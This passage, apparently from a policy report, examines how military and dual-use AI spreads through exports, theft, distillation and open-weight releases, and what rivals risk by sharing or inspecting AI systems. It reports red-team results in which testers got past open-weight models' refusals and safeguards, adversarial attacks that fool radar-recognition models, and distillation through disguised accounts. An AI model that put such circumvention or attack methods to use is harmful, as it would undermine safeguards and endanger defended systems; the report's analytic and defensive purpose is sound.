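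Exports can bring autonomous weapons into other countries' wars. In 2020, forces allied with the Libyan government in Tripoli used Turkish Kargu-2 drones against retreating soldiers of the commander Khalifa Haftar. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that the drones could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel didn't show that any drone had chosen its own target, although many newspapers reported that one had.

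An exporter can also share a limited version of a system. The United States gave Ukraine a version of its Maven software that showed commanders a clearer picture of the battlefield. According to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*, this version left out sensitive information and the most advanced American features, so it didn't provide precise targeting data.

### Theft and hiring

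In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while he was setting up a business in China. The files described how to build and run large groups of AI chips. Anyone using the files would still have needed the chips, the buildings and experienced engineers.

Armies can also copy equipment they capture. Iran obtained an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in December 2011 and later displayed its own versions. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone with a very similar shape. A drone's shape is the easiest part to copy, and there is little public evidence that the Iranian versions matched the original's sensors or its ability to avoid radar. Still, Iran now makes many of its own drones. Bazoobandi's policy study for the German research institute GIGA describes Iran, Türkiye, Saudi Arabia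 and the Emirates as moving from imports towards their own production.

The clearest case of technology spreading through hiring involves hacking rather than AI. Between 2016 and 2019, three former American intelligence and military personnel worked as managers for a company in the United Arab Emirates and helped it develop tools that could break into phones without any action by the owner. In 2021 they agreed to pay about $1.7 million to avoid prosecution on charges that included doing this work without an export licence.

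Countries can gain general AI skill without recruiting people in secret. William Hannas, an analyst at CSET, told Reuters in 2024 that leading Chinese and American AI scientists work together too much for anyone to shut China out, according to Pakistan Today's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. If the answers include the steps of the reasoning, the new model can learn those too. The developer doesn't need access to the stronger model's weights, only an account to use it.

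Distillation means training one AI model on the output of another. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of doing this on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. The agencies say the six companies collected billions of tokens (words or parts of words), probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around bans on Chinese customers. Moonshot allegedly trained its Kimi K3 model partly on output from Claude Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. Anthropic had already complained of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges, according to Forkast.

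China's government replied on 9 September. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning had not read the reports but said that China's progress in AI came from self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). The Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless. It described distillation as a common, neutral technique, said that American companies also distil Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese firms, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

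The two governments disagree less about the technique than these statements suggest. The American agencies also call distillation legitimate and useful, but they object to its scale, the disguised accounts and the breach of the American companies' terms. The ministry's comparison with American companies doesn't address these complaints, because Chinese developers publish their weights for others to use.

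But the advisory has an error in its dates. It lists the models that DeepSeek allegedly copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which weren't released until August and September 2025. The error doesn't refute the main accusation, but it is a reason to be careful with the details. The agencies also say that distillation makes development "significantly shorter" without saying by how much.

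Distillation may not transfer every skill equally well. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. K3 did much better on general tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained it mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge and programming. If so, the weakness didn't last, because Moonshot's next model was much better at hacking three months later.

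Distillation, which trains a new model on an existing model's outputs, mainly spreads commercial AI that armies then adapt. Rivals usually can't query a secret military model, such as one that tracks submarines, but captured hardware is an exception. An army that recovers an enemy interceptor with a working recognition model can show the model thousands of pictures, record the labels and train a similar model on them, even if it can't extract the original.

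### How far behind are open-weight models?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag by finding when a public closed model first scored as well on an index of many tests. The best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete.

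Open-weight models are further behind in hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute compared models on short hacking tasks and long simulated attacks. It found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten in most of 2025. Another comparison, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, Barry), covers GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

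| Source | What it measures | Open-weight models | Lag behind public closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | 93 days |
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (best American) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | The best at each time | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | The best at each time | 4.4 months |
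| AISI | Hacking, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Companies also have private models that may have reached the same scores earlier, so the lag behind the best existing model is probably longer. None of the figures measures performance on a military task, such as recognising drones in fog. On such tasks, the quality of the footage could matter more than the age of the model.

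### Publishing a model with fewer hacking skills

Moonshot tried to publish a strong model while limiting its usefulness to hackers. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, and released the weights on 4 November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

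| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. This is not surprising, since K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training, including in programming, and finding mistakes in code takes many of the same skills as exploiting them.

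People who download the model can also train it on the missing material. That takes data, computing power and some skill, so it is harder than getting past the refusals of a model that already knows how to hack. AISI's testers overcame DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by trying again. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI's experience with DeepSeek is consistent with their results.

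A company could treat military images similarly, for example by removing pictures of armoured vehicles from the training data of a public image model. This would barely slow an army, which has plenty of them already, but it might slow a small armed group slightly more.

### Why advanced weapons are hard to copy

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) argues that latecomers cannot catch up cheaply by copying the leader. In its first case, Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship with unusually heavy guns, in 1906, and Germany had comparable ships within a few years. In its second, China struggled to match American stealth fighters despite globalisation, espionage and much easier communication.

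Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to complexity. In a stealth fighter, the shape, engine, sensors and software all affect each other, and a tiny flaw in one can ruin the whole aircraft. In an article for War on the Rocks, they give the example of software with 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines, a rate that would leave 29,500 defects in a fighter with five million lines of code. *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that a thief who steals the plans still has to find and fix such problems through expensive trial and error.

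The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) argues that if complexity were enough to stop imitators, governments wouldn't need export controls. It also notes that states can buy advanced weapons instead of copying them. The 2014 USCC testimony *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* attributes better Chinese weapons to improved manufacturing combined with foreign technology obtained through trade and espionage. Stolen plans are more useful to a country that can already build most of the product.

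China has since put hundreds of J-20 stealth fighters into service. A rival worried about those fighters has little reason to care whether China imitated the technology cheaply, even if, as Gilli and Gilli could argue, it took decades and a great deal of Chinese research.

Michael Horowitz's 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power* argues that a military innovation spreads slowly if it costs its adopters a lot or forces them to reorganise. Few navies operate aircraft carriers well, because carriers are expensive and take years of practice. Suicide bombing costs very little, but some long-established groups, such as the Basque group ETA, never adopted it because it didn't fit how they worked. In his recent article on AI and nuclear stability, Horowitz expects psychology and organisational behaviour to shape how people use AI more than the technology itself does.

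### Which of these limits apply to software?

A copied program is identical to the original, including the fixes its makers spent years finding. This removes the main obstacle Gilli and Gilli describe, as long as the recipient uses the program for the same job on the same equipment. Connecting a recognition model to a different camera or drone requires another round of trial and error.

**Computing power** limits who can run the largest models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly three trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At half a byte each, they take up about 1.5 terabytes, around fifty times the memory of a good laptop, so an army that wants to run the model privately needs expensive servers. But a model that recognises drones has to fit on a cheap chip aboard an interceptor, so almost anyone can run it.

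Data is a stronger limit in war because models do worse in unfamiliar terrain and against new types of drone. The recipient needs recent pictures from its own front, and somebody has to label them.

Integration also remains hard. Crews have to learn when the model makes mistakes, radios have to work under jamming, and somebody has to decide who can authorise a shot. Horowitz's argument about organisations applies here almost unchanged, but it applies less to office tasks such as summarising reports, where a staff officer can start using a downloaded language model the same day.

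### What would the recipient have had anyway?

The effect of openness is the difference between what a recipient has with a published model and what it would have had if nobody had published it. The recipient may get a capability sooner, get a better one, or both.

Suppose a state is building a model that recognises attack drones and would finish it in eight months. A leading state publishes a better one today. At first sight, the recipient gains eight months. But it also needs cameras, interceptors and trained crews, which will take R months to prepare, whatever happens with the model. It can field the system only when both parts are ready, so:

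months gained = max(8, R) − max(0, R)

If everything else is ready today, the recipient gains the full eight months. If R is 3, it gains five. If R is 8 or more, it gains no time, because the crews and equipment would have been the last to arrive anyway.

To include quality, suppose that R is 3 and that the recipient's enemy sends 200 drones a month, of which the recipient's current defences stop 100. The recipient would stop 160 with its own model and 180 with the published one.

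| | Months 1–3 | Months 4–8 | Months 9–12 | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without publication | 100 a month | 100 a month | 160 a month | 1,440 |
| With publication | 100 a month | 180 a month | 180 a month | 1,920 |

Publication lets the recipient stop 480 more drones in the first year, 300 because it has a working system five months earlier and 180 because the system is better. Simply comparing the published model with today's defences would give 720, while arguing that the recipient would have caught up anyway would give zero.

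The eight-month figure is a guess. If the recipient's own project had an even chance of producing nothing within a year, the expected gain would be 600 drones. The calculation also assumes that the enemy doesn't adapt. An enemy that can download the same model may learn to fool it, which would reduce the gain.

The test suggests that Meta's openness contributed little to ChatBIT. By June 2024, Chinese companies had published models of similar size, such as Baichuan-13B and Alibaba's Qwen-14B. The PLA researchers could have used one of those instead, with a delay of perhaps a few weeks.

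The cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro look more useful by this standard. Hackers could already download DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which scored higher on Moonshot's test than the released K3.1 Pro did. Judging by those scores, the release gave them nothing new, whereas the uncut version would have raised the best available score by almost five points. This evidence is not conclusive, because it comes from one test of one skill.

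This reasoning can mislead when several companies use it. Moonshot can say that its model adds little because DeepSeek's is already available, and DeepSeek can later defend a release of its own by pointing to Moonshot's next model. Each may be right about its own release, but together the releases make strong hacking tools available to everyone. A government that regulates publication should therefore also ask what would happen if all the leading companies held back.

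The value of a month's delay also varies from case to case. A few months' lead could matter a great deal to an army in the middle of a war, and much less to one that expects ten years of peace. CSIS's *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield* argues that the side that adapts first gains an "often insurmountable edge", and gives the British tank of the First World War as an example. The example is weak, since the war lasted another two years after the first tanks attacked.

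Delaying the spread of a capability is also more useful when somebody uses the time. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that was unusually good at hacking, only to selected organisations that secure software. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before comparable models became widely available, according to Fasano and colleagues. In August, the open model GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to the public. The head start lasted only about four months, but that was long enough to find flaws that attackers would otherwise have found with GLM-5.3.

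### States and armed groups

A technologically advanced state usually has engineers, data and money, so publishing a model mostly saves it time. An armed group might never have trained the model itself, so publication can give it an entire capability it would otherwise lack, even if it has only twenty drones to use it on.

Armed groups have gained from commercial technology before. Islamic State used shop-bought quadcopters to drop grenades on Iraqi troops in Mosul in 2016 and 2017. It didn't have to design a stable small aircraft, because toy and camera companies had already done so. There is little public evidence that an armed group has used modern AI to choose targets in battle, and simpler methods may still be good enough for most groups.

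Hacking is a more immediate concern because it needs no aircraft. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build an attack on Firefox from published security fixes that had not yet reached users. The computing cost about $1,000. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far. A small group could afford any of these amounts.

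These results don't mean that such a group could shut down an army's command network, because AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders. The British and American agencies that tested Kimi K3 judged that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone directed it and gave it initial access. That description might fit a hospital or a small weapons supplier better than an air force.

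Openness also helps the people who defend those systems. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that tools that stop one attack can stop millions. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. This objection seems right for the first months after a release, but defenders' position may improve once they have had time to install fixes.

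### What do export controls add?

The same test applies to restrictions, but it measures how much later the recipient gets something because of them. A recipient needs several things to build a system and gets each by the fastest available route. A control therefore delays the system only if it blocks the fastest route to one of those things and that item then arrives last.

If the same recipient wanted a large language model, developing its own would take another eight months, buying the server chips it needs would normally take two, and everything else would take three.

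| | Chips arrive in 2 months | Chips smuggled in 5 months | No chips for 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model not published | Ready in month 8 | Ready in month 8 | Ready in month 12 |
| Model published | Ready in month 3 | Ready in month 5 | Ready in month 12 |

A control that holds back the chips for a year delays the recipient by an extra four months if the model is unpublished, and by nine if anyone can download it. So chip controls can matter more when models are open, if the recipient needs the restricted chips to run them. Controls can also delay the training of the recipient's own model, which the table leaves out. If smugglers deliver the chips within five months, most of the extra delay disappears. Forkast mentions reports that Moonshot obtained restricted Nvidia chips through Thailand.

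Controls on publishing weights look weak if only one country applies them. By Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model trails the best Chinese one by about three months. If the United States had banned its companies from publishing weights in December 2026, a foreign army that wanted the most capable free model would still have downloaded Kimi, a Chinese model. A ban would have a larger effect if China adopted one too, or if American companies regained the lead in open models. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

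Controls on people and services can achieve more in specialised fields. Many engineers can fine-tune a chatbot, but few have worked on naval sonar, so a law that stops a sonar engineer from advising a rival could delay that rival by years. Such a law would do much less to stop a rival from building a model that recognises drones and runs on a cheap chip. For that model, recent combat footage is probably the hardest thing to replace, and its owner can refuse to share it.

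## What does sharing reveal about the side that shares?

A state that refuses to share its combat footage stops a rival from training on it and hides what its own cameras miss. Hiding those gaps is a reason to refuse even when the rival would gain no technology. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) calls this problem the transparency-security trade-off, in which an arrangement open enough to prove that a state is keeping a promise may also show an enemy how to attack it.

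### How inspections can undermine a deal

Coe and Vaynman model a state that could secretly build a new weapon and another state, the inspector, that wants to prevent this. In a deal, the first state doesn't arm, and in return the inspector gives it better terms in their disputes. The inspector has to be likely enough to catch cheating (the transparency requirement) without learning so much that it would rather attack (the security requirement).

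In a hypothetical example, the states divide benefits worth 1 each year and value next year's benefits at 90% of this year's, so all current and future benefits are worth 10 today. Without a deal they fight, which leaves the inspector with 6 and the other state with 3 and destroys the remaining 1. The other state can spend 0.1 a year on a secret weapon, with a 20% chance of success each year. Success would raise its share from 3 to 7, so an attempt is worth 0.9 × 0.2 × 4 − 0.1 = 0.62.

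The most the inspector can offer for good behaviour is the 1 that fighting would destroy. A cheat loses this reward if the weapon works, because everyone then sees it, or if the attempt fails and the inspector detects it, which happens with probability τ. The deal therefore needs

0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8τ) × 1 ≥ 0.62, so τ ≥ 61%.

Suppose that spies and satellites detect only 40% of attempts. The inspector then has to see inside the other state, and what it sees may improve its prospects in a war from 6 to some higher value, W. Either side can now break the deal. The inspector could attack next year, or the other state could expel the inspectors and arm. These two options, plus this year's benefits, must be worth no more than the 10 that the deal preserves:

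1 + 0.9W + 0.9 × (0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 3) − 0.1 ≤ 10, so W ≤ 6.31.

The table assumes that whatever the inspector gains in a war, the other state loses.

| Rise in W for each extra 10 points of detection | Detection needed | Most detection the other state can safely allow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 100% | Deal |
| 0.05 | 64% | 100% | Deal |
| 0.2 | 82% | 56% | No deal |

The detection needed also rises, because a state that has exposed its weaknesses has more to gain from a new weapon.

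If inspections reveal nothing useful for war, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, because a state can admit more inspectors. So the fear of cheating can't explain on its own why arms control is rare. A simple announcement about military AI needs less proof than an arms limit, but a state that wants a rival to believe the announcement soon faces the same problem, because the proof may reveal information useful for war.

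### Evidence from arms control

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed United Nations inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that hid weapons work and guarded him. The CIA had penetrated inspection teams while the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow Saddam. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' requests would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

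Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war in 2003 without the trade-off. That is hard to know, since Washington also wanted Saddam gone for other reasons. The recordings are much better evidence for the narrower claim that a government with no banned weapons can still have good reason to keep inspectors out.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships without any inspections, because spies and reporters could see a battleship under construction. Talks on armies and air forces failed. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how small its stocks of war material were, which the minister in charge of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". Part of the danger was that France, a friend, might have stopped trusting Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

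In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised that it couldn't accept such visits to its own factories. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed more limited inspections. At one production plant, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Military AI has no such sensor yet, though some researchers hope to build one into computer chips.

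Soviet political leaders accepted inspections partly because they decided that their generals were protecting their own bureaucracy more than the country. How dangerous openness looks therefore depends on who is judging. This makes the theory harder to test, because a researcher who knows that a treaty succeeded can easily conclude that the risk was small. Coe and Vaynman reduce this problem by relying on what officials wrote at the time.

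### Why military AI is hard to check

In 2023 Vaynman and Tristan Volpe examined 24 weapons technologies to find out which ones states can limit. They rated each on two properties, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more widely it is used, the more unrelated secrets an inspector might come across.

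| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: limits were easiest to agree | Warships: states relied on spying or restricted visits |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: states accepted intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since about 1970: almost no agreements |

Nuclear inspectors have to look closely, but they learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft from examining a reactor. Spacecraft are harder to inspect without revealing other technology. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so in the late 1970s the Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States refused. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections thorough enough to verify a ban could expose too much about other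 American systems.

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the same group as drones and satellites. A model that recognises drones fits there because it has no size or shape that a satellite could photograph, and an army can easily retrain an airport's version for military use. An inspector who examined the model closely enough to know its purpose would also learn about the army's cameras, its data and probably other weapons that use similar software.

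This placement is reasonable for AI in general but less certain for individual systems. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that serve only as components of weapons, so their 24 cases don't directly test much of military AI. Some military AI also has few uses, but inspecting even a narrow system can expose secrets. To inspect a program that tracks missile submarines, for example, an inspector would have to examine the navy's sonar recordings, which are among its most closely guarded secrets.

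Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do with such technologies instead of what they own, much like the rules for drone encounters that CNAS discusses. Under such rules, however, a rival learns of a violation only after a drone has come too close. Technology also isn't the only influence on whether rivals reach agreements. In a later book, Vaynman argues that a change of leader or social unrest can lead rivals to accept agreements they had previously avoided, some with intensive verification.

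### Why states sometimes reveal their secrets

A new tank still works after the enemy learns about it, but a method of disabling missiles through a software flaw may stop working once the enemy repairs the flaw. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, suggest that a government can reveal a capability if it has another way to do the same job or if the rival would struggle to counter it, but should hide one that is unique and easy to counter.

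In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the United States released intercepted Soviet radio conversations to show that Moscow was lying. It had other sources of intelligence, and changing communications would have been slow and expensive for the Soviet air defence forces. By contrast, the United States allegedly kept quiet about CANOPY WING, a programme for interfering with Soviet military command, because Soviet engineers could fairly easily have fixed the weaknesses it exploited. American leaders also hid their success in tracking Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s. After a spy ring revealed it, the United States needed years to recover even part of its ability to track them.

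Earlier scholars mostly thought that states gained little by revealing such secrets. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that a long peacetime rivalry can make it worthwhile, using Cold War submarine hunting as their main case. But they focus mainly on impressing a rival rather than calming it. A navy that proves it can find missile submarines may deter its rival from some acts, but it also gives that rival a reason to fear for its second-strike capability. A disclosure that impresses a rival can therefore still make a crisis more dangerous.

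A state can share some information about a weapon and withhold the rest. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, points out that a navy can show that its missiles hit ships at a certain range while keeping the technical data secret. He adds that secrecy also has a military drawback, because crews who never practise with a weapon in realistic conditions may use it badly.

How much a side can safely share depends on the kind of military AI. An **electronic-warfare system** jams or misleads enemy radios and radars. Suppose one uses AI to identify unfamiliar radar signals and choose how to jam them. If a rival learned which signals the system recognises, it might change its own signals with a software update. The owner could safely say little more than that the system exists and that a person has to switch it on.

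A logistics planner that predicts when helicopter parts will wear out works just as well if a rival knows about it, so its owner can describe the method fairly safely. Sharing the planner's data is riskier because the data shows how many helicopters can't fly and which spare parts have run out, much the same information that Britain wanted to hide in the 1930s.

The risk of sharing information about a recognition model depends on which details are disclosed. A rival can do little with the knowledge that interceptors chase only uncrewed aircraft, but it can exploit their error rate in fog or any weakness it finds in the model's weights. A weakness matters more if the rival can exploit it quickly. Repainting a drone might take a day, while designing a new airframe could take months.

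### Does access make a model easier to deceive?

Someone who has a model's weights can study how it reaches its answers and search for inputs it gets wrong. Even without the weights, an attacker who knows the model's general design or has similar training data can build a useful stand-in for it, according to *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on image-recognition systems.

*SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that identify ten types of vehicle in radar images. The models identified between 96% and 99.7% of unaltered images correctly. With full access to each model, the researchers altered images it had identified correctly, and the models then misidentified an average of 79% of them. The best of three standard defences reduced the attack's success rate against one model from 82% to 63%.

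These results come from altered image files, and the researchers say the same effect is still difficult to achieve with a real vehicle. In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) simulated physical changes to the scene around a vehicle and deceived a radar model 69% of the time, again with full access to the model. They found no published case of anyone doing this to a working radar system. An army that publishes its weights today therefore gives a rival a promising start on a countermeasure more than a finished one.

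Neither study shows how much of the success came from having access. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), a study of programs that detect faked media, gives a better comparison. When researchers prepared alterations on a single stand-in model, chosen without knowing how well it matched the target, the alterations succeeded only about 7% of the time on average. When the researchers instead counted an item as a success if at least one of many stand-ins produced a successful alteration, the rate for the typical target was 97%.

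The second figure is an upper limit, because an attacker who can't try the alterations on the real model doesn't know which will work. Secrecy therefore seems to help, but it is weak protection against someone who can build many stand-in models and check the results on the real one. A captured interceptor might allow such checks, even if its owner never published anything.

An army that adapts an open-weight model also unintentionally reveals part of its system. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of programs that detect cars from the air, describes the most practical threat as an attacker who has the public model and similar data but not the defender's final version. Keeping the final version secret still makes sense, but a rival can start from the public model.

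### What the recipient has to fear

A recipient of a rival's model can't be sure that it contains no hidden function, much as Pakistani officials feared that American nuclear locks might contain off-switches. Even if the model has no hidden function, the giver keeps an identical copy and can use it to look for ways to deceive the recipient's defences in its own laboratory. The recipient can reduce this risk, but not remove it, by retraining the model on secret data.

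The recipient may also come to depend on the giver. If only the giver has the footage and engineers to keep a drone-recognition model up to date, it can weaken the recipient's defence by not updating the model. An ally may accept this dependence in return for a better system, but a rival probably shouldn't unless it keeps a working alternative.

Information can also be dangerous because it may be false. In the 1980s the United States reportedly let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft worked while misleading it about how they worked. French intelligence had obtained documents that showed American officials what Soviet spies were looking for. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. Green and Long consider the deception an apparent success, but stealth is hard to counter anyway, so the false information may have made little difference.

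Strategists still recommend selective disclosure. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken studies how the United States revealed the B-1 and B-2 bombers and the F-117 stealth aircraft, among other cases, to gain a strategic advantage. According to an article in War on the Rocks, revealing some capabilities and hiding others can persuade adversaries to waste money on weapons that don't help them. Chinese officials can read this advice too, so if Washington tells them that its submarine-tracking AI doesn't work, they have to consider that the claim may be meant to stop them from making their submarines quieter.

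### Can a state share less and still reassure?

States could limit what they reveal by disclosing information in stages. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024), in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, suggest starting with the results of evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. If trust grows, states could also exchange the testers' questions and answer questionnaires about their data. Either side can stop if the other doesn't reciprocate.

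But the rival keeps what a state has already revealed, even if relations collapse. The early stages of sharing are safe largely because they reveal little, so they may not reassure anyone. Sharing in stages works better for information that loses its military value with time, such as test results for a model the army has since replaced. Those results reveal less about the current model, but they can show that the army tests its systems seriously.

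A trusted third party could in principle avoid the trade-off by sending inspectors who would see everything and report only whether the state had kept its promise. This can fail, as it did when the United States reportedly used UNSCOM, the UN commission that inspected Iraq, for spying. An AI inspectorate could be even more vulnerable, because a dishonest inspector could leave with a complete copy of a small recognition model, which a nuclear inspector can't do with a reactor. Many of the people qualified for the job have also worked for the companies or governments they would be inspecting.

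Inspectors could stay away from the most sensitive places. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman defend this limit, arguing that imperfect transparency may be enough and that Iran might have rejected anything more. It's harder to separate sites this way with AI, because an army can copy a model from a site that inspectors visit to one they don't.

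Sharing test results instead of systems reveals less about how a state built its model. It can also help after an accident, because a government's claim that a model malfunctioned is more believable, Shoker and colleagues argue, if it disclosed the fault beforehand. But an enemy may be able to exploit the same fault that could cause an accident. A state can reduce this risk by choosing what to report. For example, it could report how often a model mistakes an airliner for a drone, which matters to a neighbour's safety but gives the neighbour's air force little help, and withhold how often the model misses drones in fog, which would help that air force choose when to attack.

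Tests also give only a partial view of what a model can do, as Shoker and colleagues acknowledge, and the state that owns the model and reports the results can choose flattering tests. The two sides could instead test the model together, using images the rival brings. This would make cheating harder, but the rival could train a copy of the model if it collected enough of its answers, so the owner would have to limit the number of images. The owner could also bring a safer model than the one its interceptors actually use. To rule that out, the rival would have to inspect the interceptors.

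## Which kinds of military AI knowledge can rivals share at acceptable risk?

A state could share anything from a notice of an accident to a complete weapon. Researchers have compared the risks of some kinds of sharing, but mainly for civilian AI.

### Four risks and four research areas

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines AI safety research that countries such as the United States and China might do together, and describes four risks. Joint work could advance the global frontier of AI capabilities, including dangerous ones. It could help a rival catch up. It could expose secrets about things other than AI, such as the weak points of a power grid, which researchers need to know to test whether an AI system could attack it. And it could give a partner an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding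 a backdoor in software that both sides use.

They then rate four areas of research against each risk.

| Research area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
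| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification mechanisms check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power its owner used to train it. Rivals can share them at relatively low risk because both sides can agree in advance on what to check, which lets them confirm a claim without showing anyone how to build better AI. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, whose members could fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. The main danger is that a partner builds in a flaw that later lets it fake compliance. Publishing the designs and paying outsiders to find flaws would reduce that danger.

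Shared protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a list of people to notify when one occurs. They get the best ratings because they mostly record what both sides already know, although governments sometimes use international standards to favour their own companies.

Sharing infrastructure is riskier because a computing cluster can train a model for a weapon as easily as it can run a safety experiment. Evaluations, which test what a model can do, also carry risk because testers have to learn how to get the best performance out of the model. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and some developers now put that instruction into their products. A rival that learns such a technique during a joint test can use it in its own systems.

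Bucknall and colleagues based these ratings on argument rather than measurement. None is worse than moderate, so the gap between the best and worst areas is fairly small. They also didn't study benefits, and a measure can be rated low-risk simply because it does very little. The ratings are therefore more useful for ruling out bad ideas than for finding good ones. The risk of exposing other secrets is also probably higher for military AI, because of the trade-off between transparency and security.

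*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) also describes research on managing AI's risks as often an "area of mutual interest" for competing countries, at least outside sensitive intellectual property. That exception covers much of military AI. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the document, including people at American and Chinese companies, so the view is widely held. But the document cites Bucknall and colleagues on this point, and Yoshua Bengio is an author of both works, so it isn't an independent test of their conclusions.

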